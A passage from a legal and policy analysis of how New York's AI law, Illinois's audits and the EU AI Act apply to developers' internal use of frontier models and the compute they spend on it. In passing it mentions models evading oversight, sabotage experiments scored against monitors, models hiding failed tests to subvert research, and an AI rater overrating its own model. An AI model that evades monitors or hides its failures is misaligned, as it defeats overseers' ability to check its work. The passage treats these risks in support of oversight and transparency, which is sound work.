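Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, this would let DIGIT ask for almost anything, including how a developer divides its compute. A developer would answer that the section goes on to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the general phrase covers only information of that kind. The statement is also poorly suited to compute shares, because developers renew it every two years or after a material change, and compute shares change materially all the time. It would work better for facts that change rarely, such as which frontier models the developer runs, released or not, and the training compute of each.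 A new internal model would then be a material change, so the developer would have to update its statement, and DIGIT would know which models to ask about.

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that these would help safety and transparency. This second power looks like the obvious basis for a compute rule, but a developer could argue that "consider" does not allow the office to impose such requirements. A court might well reject that argument, because that reading would make the sentence nearly pointless. The clause's examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols, and copies of frameworks. The list is expressly open-ended, but none of the examples is a regularly reported statistic.

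The first part may be the safer basis for a rule. The Act already requires a summary and tells the office to set up a way of submitting it, and a rule on what the summary must contain implements that duty. Such a rule would also make the penalties easier to use, because a summary with only four of six required numbers would plainly fall short.

The third power is to publish. From 2028, DIGIT's annual report must include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety" and recommended changes to the Act. The office could publish an industry-wide compute share if it had the figures, or recommend that the legislature require them if it didn't, but this power doesn't let it collect them. The report may not compromise trade secrets, which is difficult with few developers. If two companies file and the office publishes their combined hours, each can subtract its own and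 learn the other's. If five file, each can learn only the average of the other four.

### What a compute rule would need

A workable rule would require developers to report H100-equivalent hours for each calendar quarter, divided into named rows. The invented developer would report three times its monthly ledger, or 300 million hours in total. The office could then calculate the share under any of the definitions discussed earlier without choosing one in advance. The rule would also have to specify whether to count rented chips, sister companies' chips, and the hours a cloud company uses to sell access to the developer's models.

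Because the Act covers only frontier models, a developer could leave internal work done by smaller models out of the figure. If 5 million of the 15 million monthly staff-and-agent hours ran on models below the threshold, the narrowest share would be 10% instead of 15%. Models with no connection to New York would also be excluded. The total, however, extends beyond the Act's scope because it includes computing around the world that is unrelated to frontier models. DIGIT would have to argue that it needs the total to interpret the other figures. Its parent department regularly collects company-wide figures from banks and insurers, so the request would not be unusual for it.

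New York's administrative procedure law requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and explain its legal basis, need and cost. Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because Chan and colleagues consider compute allocation relatively easy for companies to track. Need would be harder to show, because the Act is about catastrophic risk and a compute share measures activity. The office could point out that every framework must address the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use, and that this risk depends partly on how much the developer uses the model. The legislature also found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary, and a table of hours fits that description better than a summary in the developer's own words.

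A developer that objected could sue in state court and argue that the office had exceeded its powers. The leading precedent is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules because a health council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. The same court relied on it in 2014 to reject New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. The developer would also argue that legislators chose a lighter law when they removed the annual audits in 2026. However, DIGIT has a stronger position than the health council had, because the Act expressly mentions additional reporting requirements. A rule on the contents of the confidential summary would probably be upheld, but a duty to publish each company's shares would be riskier, partly because companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

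In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", Mondaq reports. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. A compute table that only New York required would be an easy example of the discordant state rules criticized in the order, even if a company could fill it in within an afternoon.

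### Illinois's audits

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's and New York's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. Legislators in California and New York dropped audits from their laws, so of the three states only Illinois requires them. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae gives a date for the first audit.

A compliance audit checks whether a company does what the law and its own framework require. It would cover internal use only as far as those requirements do, and compute only if one of them involved a compute figure. None of the requirements that The Paypers lists for the three states involves one.

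An audit could still make a company measure its internal use. If the invented developer's framework promised a safety review for any model that uses more than a million hours a month internally, an auditor would need each model's hours to check the promise, so someone would have to meter them, even if the auditor reported only that the company had complied. A vaguer promise would leave the auditor little to check, so audits give developers another reason to keep figures out of their frameworks unless a state requires numbers.

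If New York did require compute figures, Illinois's auditors probably wouldn't check them, because the figures would be owed under another state's law.

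## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: models used only by their developer

California's and New York's laws explicitly mention internal use. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not, so it is unclear whether it covers a model used only by its developer (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). The answer matters for measurement because the Act requires developers to record figures that the two state laws don't, including the computing and energy used in training.

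These duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the California and New York threshold. At the training speeds assumed earlier, the hypothetical developer's 137,000 chips could do that much computing in about two days.

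### Models, systems and "own use"

The Act distinguishes an AI model, which is the trained network, from an AI system, which adds whatever people need to use the model, such as a chat window or tools for running code. A company can bring either one under the Act by placing it on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A company can also bring a system under the Act by putting it into service, which Article 3(11) defines as supplying it for first use, either directly to whoever will operate it or "for own use in the Union".

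A developer that gives its Dublin engineers an unreleased coding agent therefore seems to put a system into service. This alone brings few relevant duties, because the strictest rules for systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring, which don't include writing code. The duties to document training compute and assess systemic risk apply to the model, and Article 2(1) mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market.

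Recital 97 connects the two. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which help courts interpret its articles but don't create duties by themselves. Under this one, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The argument for covering internal models then has four steps:

1. The developer connects an unreleased model to its code, chips and other tools, so the model becomes part of a system.
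2. Staff in the EU start using the system, so the developer has put it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models apply, even though no customer has ever used the model.

Pistillo finds this more persuasive than the alternatives. A model without tools can do little research, so nearly every internal model that does useful work is part of a system. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

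Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that "placing on the market" can be read broadly enough to include a company supplying itself. EU guidance on product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But this reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. It also stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", and he doubts that it would prevail.

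### Objections to covering internal models

The four-step argument depends on Recital 97. Pistillo argues elsewhere in the chapter that a recital can help to explain an article but can't override it. A developer would say that Article 2(1) deliberately leaves out putting a model into service, and that Recital 97 can't add it back. The Commission would answer that the recital only explains what "placed on the market" means. I expect a court would find the Commission's answer reasonable, but none has ruled on it.

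Another weakness is that Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union" without making clear what that means for a model running on American servers. A developer could try to stay outside the Act by denying access to its European staff, just as it could avoid New York's law by denying access to staff there. Pistillo notes that Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU, for example when an internal agent's research results go to colleagues in Paris. But that provision covers systems, so the duties for models would still depend on Recital 97.

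The biggest obstacle is in Recital 97 itself, under which the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these aren't essential to anything it supplies to others and don't affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception applies even when the developer has built the model into a system. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but examines at length only the objections based on the Act's two exclusions for research.

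The exception also supports the reading that the duties cover some internal models. If they never applied to internal use, there would be no reason to exempt only the internal processes that aren't essential. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also support this reading. According to Pistillo, their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". That example presumably covers only processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights, since otherwise it would contradict the recital. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

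### The exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes AI models and systems that a provider builds and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

Article 2(8) excludes work done on a model, such as training and testing a new one, while Article 2(6) covers models that do research themselves. On Pistillo's reading, the Article 2(8) exclusion ends once the developer gives the model to its staff as a working tool, because the developer has then put a system into service.

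Article 2(6) depends on what counts as scientific research. The Act doesn't define the term, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions using less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts work on scaling up production as product-oriented. This suggests two tests for AI research, its scale and its purpose.

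Some AI research would pass both tests. Researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, and OpenAI trained simplified models resembling its old GPT-2 to see how their internal computations work. Research on using chips more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in current products would instead be product-oriented. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, made the company's data centres and model training more efficient, including the training of the models behind AlphaEvolve.

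Neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is a very large project, but it is still science, and the EU's data protection law treats privately funded technological development as scientific research. Purpose is hard to judge too, because a general finding about how models learn may be published as science and then used in a product the next year. The Act also sets no limit on exempt research comparable to the one-tonne limit, such as a maximum number of chip-hours.

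### A model that only does AI research

Suppose the invented developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and never sells it. The model uses 10 million accelerator-hours a month to design experiments and write training code for a successor, which the developer plans to sell. Some of the staff who use the first model work in the EU.

| Provision | What the developer could argue | How the Commission could answer |
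|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | The developer is still training and adjusting the model | Staff already rely on it for their work |
| Article 2(6) | AI research is science | The research serves a commercial product |
| Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research before market placement | The model does nothing but research | Recital 97 treats the model as already on the market |
| Recital 97, purely internal processes | No customer needs the model, and writing code affects nobody's rights | The developer's future products depend on the research |

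The developer's argument from Article 2(8) is weak for a model that runs 10 million hours a month, though it would be stronger for one in its first weeks of use. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move gradually from experiments to routine work, with no single moment of deployment.

Article 2(6) is also unlikely to help this developer, because a general-purpose model is hard to describe as specifically developed for science, and the research leads directly to a product. Article 3(63) is circular here because it excludes models used for research until they reach the market, and whether this model has reached the market is disputed.

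That leaves the exception for internal processes, which I think is the developer's best argument. The developer could keep selling its current models without the research agents, so the agents aren't essential to any existing service. The Commission's answer gets stronger as the agents do more of the work. If they write most of the training code, the developer may be unable to build its next product without them. The test is awkward to apply because doing so properly would require measuring how much the developer relies on its agents.

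I lean towards thinking the Act covers this model, because the exception seems meant for companies that use a model for tasks like sorting their own invoices. But a developer could reasonably disagree and file nothing until the Commission or a court told it otherwise. The developer's case would be much stronger for a model built and used only to study how models fail, because Article 2(6) probably excludes such a model whatever Recital 97 means.

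### Models that the developer also sells

The scope question is mostly settled once a developer sells the model. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, before and after release. Providers of models with systemic risk must therefore assess those risks during development, internal use and sale.

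Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate from the research group METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If a developer plans to sell a model, its duties to assess risk also cover this period of internal use.

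They don't extend to a different model. In the earlier example, a developer uses a large unreleased model to write training data for a smaller one that it sells. The two models come from separate pre-training runs, so they have separate lifecycles, and selling the small one doesn't place the large one on the market. Whether the Act covers the large model still depends on Recital 97.

### How training compute is counted

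The Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. A provider that expects to stay under the threshold must keep monitoring its compute.

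A notification must contain the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it, which is more information than California receives. But the figure is the estimate that triggered the notification, and the provider may have made it before training started, so it may differ from the compute eventually used.

The guidelines distinguish a model's training compute from its cumulative training compute, and the systemic-risk threshold uses the cumulative figure. Under Recital 111, the cumulative figure includes compute for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". California's law doesn't mention synthetic data.

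This matters a lot for the invented developer, which uses 20 million hours a month for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If all of that work served one model and ran at the training speed assumed earlier, it would total about 2.9 × 10^25 operations a month, nearly three times the EU threshold. The notification would combine this with pre-training in a single number, so the Commission couldn't tell how much of the total came from models producing data for other models.

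It's less clear whether the 15 million hours that staff and agents use count toward the compute figure. An agent that writes better training code is loosely part of an activity intended to improve the next model. But the recital's examples all produce the model or its training data directly, and I doubt the drafters meant to include an engineer's coding assistant. If they did, the compute figure would be a partial measure of internal use.

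The guidelines give two ways to estimate the total, one based on hardware and one on architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, speed and rate of use. The architecture method uses the size of the model and the amount of data that passed through it. A developer that uses the hardware method needs to know the chip-hours used in each training run, so it would already keep some of the records that a compute ledger requires.

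The Commission would probably reject the argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk because it never leaves the company. It accepts arguments that a model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it rejects arguments based on safeguards. Keeping a model behind the company's own access controls looks like a safeguard.

### The code of practice

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models briefly, and a voluntary code drafted by independent experts gives the details. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but it isn't conclusive evidence. Companies that don't sign the code still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

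In August 2025 the Commission listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code. In a statement reproduced with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had drafted it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

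Signatories produce two main documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One is a framework describing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. The other is a Model Report, which applies this process to a particular model and includes evaluation results, safeguards and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable.

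The duty to write a framework doesn't depend on releasing a model. A signatory must write one for the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and must finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A company that notifies the Commission when training begins could therefore have to supply a framework months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

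A signatory need not produce a Model Report until it places the model on the market. This follows from the Act, which requires providers to document each model they place on the market. The timing also fits the report's purpose, because much of the report explains the decision to go ahead. A framework makes sense without a product launch because it describes the company's general procedures, and it may be "high-level" under the code.

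Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Office would mainly see the framework and serious incident reports for a model that never leaves the company. That holds if the model doesn't count as placed on the market. But the code uses the Act's definitions, so if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, a signatory should also have to submit a detailed Model Report for it. If the Act covers research-only models, signatories would have to submit both the framework and the report for those too.

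### What a Model Report contains about internal use

Under Measure 7.1, the signatory's Model Report must describe the model's past and expected uses, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. It also defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so a signatory that uses a model to build or test other models must report that use.

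The code requires only a description, so a signatory needn't state any quantities, such as its internal chip-hours, tokens, number of agents or number of staff with access. The invented developer could say that its model writes training code, grades the outputs of other models and helps to design evaluations. This would be a fair answer whether the model used 1 million hours a month or 45 million.

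In other parts of the report, the signatory must describe which versions of the model are on the market or in use, including how their safeguards differ, so it should mention a "helpful-only" version that its researchers use. It must also describe, at a high level, the techniques and assets it will use to develop the model over the next six months, including other AI models. "Assets" might include computing power, but the measure does not require a figure. The code does require specific numbers elsewhere, such as at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

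Even without quantities, the EU report is more informative than the summaries California and New York require, which needn't list the model's uses, because it must cover the model's use in AI development. Through Measure 7.1, the AI Office would learn that a model was helping to build its successor, and could ask further questions. The code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and includes autonomously creating or improving AI models among the ways humans might lose control.

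The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### When more inference compute requires an update

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. One example in Measure 7.6 is a material change in the model's capabilities through more training, new tools or an "increase in inference compute".

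A model often solves problems it would otherwise fail when it uses more inference compute, either by reasoning for longer or by trying many solutions and choosing the best. An evaluation that gave the model ten minutes per task may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do in ten hours.

It is less clear whether the measure covers a rise in the total. Suppose the invented developer triples its staff-and-agent hours from 15 to 45 million a month by running three times as many copies of the same agent. No single copy is more capable, but the code lists running many copies in parallel as a possible source of risk, and a material change in a model's use is a separate ground for an update. I think the developer should update its report, although it could argue that three times as much of the same work isn't a different use.

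The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could treat each of many small changes as immaterial. A rise of 10% a month seems minor each time, but it triples the total within a year. Even if the developer updates, it must explain what has changed but need not report the number of hours.

Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one the signatory has already assessed. California's summaries are due every three months by default.

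Under the framework, signatories must run lighter evaluations at set trigger points throughout a model's life, and may define those points by time, training compute, inference compute or other measures. A company that chose inference compute would have to meter it and explain its trigger to the AI Office. The Office would then know the trigger level and could infer from an evaluation that use had passed it. Most companies will probably prefer a trigger such as a date, which requires no metering.

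Incident reports could also reveal internal use. If a signatory's model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. This rule applies throughout the model's lifecycle and doesn't have SB 53's high minimum for casualties or damage. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which SB 53 didn't cover, would probably qualify if the Act covered the model. The signatory would have to describe the chain of events and any failed safeguards, but not how many hours the agents had run without trouble.

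### The figures that the EU collects

The Act's annexes list what providers must document. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories can record most of this in a standard Model Documentation Form, which covers compute and energy use, and must keep the form for at least ten years. The form is in the code's transparency chapter, which applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

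| Document | Compute or energy figures | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of systemic risk (Article 52) | Cumulative training compute in FLOP | The Commission, within two weeks |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy consumption | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Model Documentation Form | The Annex XI figures, plus the compute that inference takes on a benchmark | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
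| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | None | Those companies |
| Model Report | None on the amount of use | The AI Office |

Nearly all these figures concern training. The benchmark figure for inference is the amount of computing the model needs for a standard piece of work. It could be used to calculate the computing spent on internal use if the developer also reported how much work the model did. For example, if a model needed 10^15 operations to write a page and the developer's staff generated a billion pages a month, internal use would take 10^24 operations a month. But neither the Act nor the code requires developers to report how much work their models do.

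The energy figures also don't measure what the model consumed in a month of use, because they cover training and rely on the benchmark as a proxy for inference energy. Data centres in the EU have separate energy reporting duties, but those apply to buildings, not to the models running in them.

Annex XIII does consider how widely a model is used. Its criteria for classifying a model as posing systemic risk, even below the compute threshold, include the numbers of registered business users and end users. These measure market reach, so a model that only its developer runs scores close to zero on both, even if it uses half of the company's chips. The Commission could still classify it based on its capabilities or training compute, if it knew about the model and the Act covered it.

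### The Commission's power to ask

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, including through access to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers.

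The Commission's power to request information is the strongest power to obtain compute figures in any of the laws discussed so far. New York's office would probably need to make a rule before it could collect a compute ledger from every developer. The Commission can send a request to a single company, as long as it states its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information it wants and sets a deadline.

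The request must be necessary for assessing compliance, so the Commission couldn't ask for a ledger just because the figures would be interesting. But Measure 7.6 would give it a good reason to ask a signatory for one. If a material increase in inference compute can require an updated report, the Commission needs to know how that compute has changed to check whether the signatory should have filed one. It could ask for monthly accelerator-hours for each model, divided between customers and internal work. A signatory might reply that only compute per task matters, which would reopen the dispute about what Measure 7.6 covers.

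Signatories must also keep records for the AI Office to request, including a detailed description of how each model is integrated into AI systems. Measure 7.1 helps the Office decide what to request, because a company that reports using its model to build other models has disclosed that internal use. Kwon and Casper's objection that a regulator can only request what it knows about is therefore weaker for a signatory's released models, but it still applies fully to a research-only model that its developer believes is outside the Act.

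The Commission would find it harder to check a company's answers than to ask for them. It could compare the company's reported hours with its training estimates or the size of its data centres, but it would need technical staff to do so. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people.

The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests, and the Commission must protect trade secrets in the replies. The public might therefore never learn that the Commission had asked a company about its internal use of AI, or what the company answered.

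## What developers could be asked to report about internal use, and what they already publish

The laws in California, New York and the EU mostly let developers decide what to write about their internal use of AI, so an official who wanted more information would first have to know what to ask for. Researchers have drafted several lists of questions. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Two of the lists nearly cover the share of a developer's compute that is not used to serve customers, but none of the published figures provides it.

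### A table of suggested disclosures

Charnock and colleagues wrote 15 questions in four categories about internal use, because earlier work had described the risks at length but had not settled what developers should report.

| Category | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to the public ones, their scores on a few public tests of AI research skill, their share of internal inference, and where they are much more capable than public models |
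| Usage | The kinds of task they do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and other safeguards, how the developer has tried to defeat them, and results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, rules for staff, which behaviour the developer watches for and how it would respond, how it revises its practices, and who has access |

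Answers to the usage questions would supply some of the information a company normally gets from customers. The share of pipeline changes that an expert reviews shows how often staff look for faults. How long an agent works without steering matters for a similar reason, since an agent that works alone for two days can build a lot on an early mistake.

Charnock and colleagues ask these questions about any model that does privileged work, the wider definition given earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrower definition, which covers only systems exclusive to their developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether customers also have the model. If an agent can edit training code, outsiders want to know how much freedom it has and who checks it, whether or not a bank has bought access to the same model. They would use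 the term "unreleased model" for a model that only its developer can use, and treat such models as a related but separate problem. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge what an unreleased model can do, and therefore how much harm a thief could do with it.

This definition classifies whole models, which makes it awkward for counting. If a developer's staff use the same model to write training code and to summarise meetings, all of its internal inference runs on an internally deployed model, however little of the work is privileged.

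For developers reluctant to answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues pick four that they think offer a large benefit for little burden or risk. These cover which concerning behaviour the developer monitors for and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews. The compute question is not among the four. They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once, but gave it a lower priority. A regulator that asked only the four questions would learn a good deal about how carefully a developer runs its agents, but not how many it runs.

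### The question about compute

The compute question reads: "What is the proportion of internal inference allocated to IDMs vs. non-IDMs?" An IDM is an internally deployed model. The developer may measure inference in operations, chip-hours or tokens, and would report an average over the month before publication. Charnock and colleagues want the figure mainly as a clue to capability, and it may work well for that purpose, because a model that gets more computing per task can often do harder tasks.

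The share of a developer's staff-and-agent hours that run on internally deployed models can't show how much compute goes to internal use instead of customers, because both numbers in the fraction measure activity inside the company. A hypothetical developer that runs 12 million of its 15 million staff-and-agent hours on these models would report 80%, and would still report 80% if both numbers tripled.

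The question can also be read in two ways. In their discussion, Charnock and colleagues describe the figure as inference on internally deployed models versus public models, but by their definition many public models are internally deployed. Suppose 5 million of the developer's 15 million hours run on models it doesn't sell. The answer is then 80% under the definition and 33% under the description in the discussion.

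The reported share also depends on which unit the developer chooses, because small models write far more tokens per chip-hour than large ones. If the developer's other 3 million hours run on small models that write four times as many tokens an hour, those models produce half of all the tokens, and a share of 80% in chip-hours becomes 50% in tokens. The averaging period matters too. If reports are 90 days apart and each averages only the last month, about two months go uncovered, perhaps including the weeks before a launch when agents were busiest.

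The smallest repair would be to ask what proportion of *all* the developer's compute went to internal work on such models. The invented developer would answer 12%, which is at least a share of the right total, although it omits the hours that staff spend on other models. A fuller question would be:

> For each calendar quarter, how many H100-equivalent accelerator-hours did you use on chips you own or rent? How many of those hours went to (a) inference for non-government customers, (b) inference for governments, (c) inference for your own staff and agents, (d) generating synthetic data, (e) reinforcement learning, (f) other training and experiments, and (g) anything else? How many of the hours in (c) were spent running models that no customer could use?

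The invented developer would report 300 million hours a quarter. Of these, 135 million served ordinary customers, 30 million served governments, and 45 million went to its staff and agents, including 15 million on unsold models. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning together took 60 million, and other training took 30 million. Readers could use these answers to calculate the narrow shares of 5% and 15% and the broader ones of 25% and 45%. Because (d) and (e) are separate, they could also include synthetic data but leave out reinforcement learning.

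The developer could give the same answers as percentages and withhold the total. Readers could still calculate every version of the non-market share, because each is a ratio.

### Other proposals

Charnock and colleagues built on earlier proposals that were less specific about what reports should contain. They say that Stix and colleagues and *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) both recommend regular reports on internal models, along with outside evaluators or an oversight body. In April 2026, Delaney and other colleagues proposed that a developer update its report whenever something invalidated its safety case, its documented argument that a use is safe enough. The developer would write more after larger increases in capability or risk.

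That rule saves developers from writing long reports when little has changed, but what it requires depends on risk rather than the amount of use. A developer that tripled the hours it ran a familiar agent could mostly reaffirm its last report if it judged the risk unchanged. Charnock and colleagues would at least require developers to report new privileged uses, whatever the developers thought of the overall risk.

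Chan and colleagues propose a more useful list for this question, with 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects that has. Some come from experiments, such as telling a model to sabotage research and counting how often the company's monitors catch it. Others come from staff surveys, logs of daily work, or company records. The twelfth metric is how compute is divided among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment.

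This is nearly the question that regulators would need. Dividing internal inference by the total would give the invented developer's 15%. Chan and colleagues include external deployment because the comparison separates automation from growth. A company that doubles both its customers and its own agents has grown, but it has not necessarily become more automated. They note that other factors, such as a more efficient way of running models or pressure from investors, can also change the split between internal and external use.

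Their metric would need some changes before it could measure non-market use. It has no separate entry for governments, and it doesn't specify whether synthetic data generation belongs under internal inference or post-training, so companies might classify it differently. It also counts operations rather than chip-hours, which makes inference look smaller because chips that are generating text often wait on their memory.

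The main practical problem is sorting the compute by use. Chan and colleagues suggest automating this with one classifier that labels each job staff submit to a computing cluster and another that labels the logs of agents and internal chats. A regulator would have to know how the classifiers assign categories, because an agent that fixes a bug affecting both a customer product and a research tool could be labeled as doing either product or research work.

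Another of their metrics, the capital share, is easier to collect but less informative about internal use. It divides the cost of compute for research and development by all research and development spending, including salaries. The invented developer's 45 million hours of internal work and training cost about $88 million at $1.95 an hour. If it also spends $40 million a month on other research costs, its capital share is 69%. Adding 30 million hours raises the share to 79%, whether the hours go to agents doing researchers' work or to one larger training run. Chan and colleagues recognise that the metric doesn't distinguish such uses and recommend reading the two metrics together.

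Two of their other metrics could partly replace customer complaints. For one, a company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record how serious any defects were, whether a human had reviewed the work, and whether anyone noticed the defects before the work went into use. The other would count attempts by models to subvert research, such as hiding a failed test. Customers report problems without being asked, but inside a company someone has to design the sampling, and its value depends on how well the company finds faults that nobody is complaining about.

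Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose the most complete accounting in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), though their aim is to verify that companies have agreed to slow down and are doing so. Each company would log every workload in a database, recording its type, GPU-hours, chip type, and the model and data involved. It would then weight the chips by speed, separate capabilities work from everything else, and publish the result.

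Their two sample disclosures are invented, but they show what information a reader would get. A company that isn't slowing down puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research, while one that is slowing down puts 20% into capabilities research and 51% into serving customers. The second company still uses 49% of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, and more than half of that is not capabilities research. A pledge to limit capabilities research could therefore leave much internal use in place, for instance if the company moved the chips to safety research or to monitoring its own agents. Customers wouldn't see that work either, so the 51% is the relevant figure for the argument about customers.

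OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, argues that the law should require OpenAI and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't propose a compute share as the measure. Anthropic plans to publish its own metrics regularly and thinks other developers could publish comparable ones. Among officials, the experts who advised California's governor in November came closest to proposing a compute share when they recommended disclosing the compute that developers use to automate AI development.

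### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, covers how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. The table lists the main figures alongside OpenAI's and an earlier claim about code.

| Published figure | Who measured it | What it counts |
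|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August 2026) | Anthropic, with Claude doing the rating | Tasks |
| About 30,000 agents at work at any one time (August 2026) | Anthropic | Agents on its most-used internal platform |
| About 90% of Anthropic's internal code is AI-generated (claimed by January 2026) | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Code |
| 6% of AI research compute goes to safety work (one week in July 2026) | Anthropic | Compute, within research and development only |
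| 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday (mid-August 2026) | OpenAI | Running time of agents in its research organisation |
| Over $600 of inference a day for the median researcher (mid-August 2026) | OpenAI | Tokens, at the prices outside developers pay |

#### Anthropic's index of automation

The 26% comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels, which run from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

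To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its own July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several degrees of detail. Claude then researched how people at the company did each kind of task and how much they relied on AI, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

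Anthropic acknowledges that using its own model to rate that model's contribution is a weakness, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model that shares the blind spots of the model it rates might consistently overrate it. But slight overrating would not explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the rating model treated the two months being compared differently.

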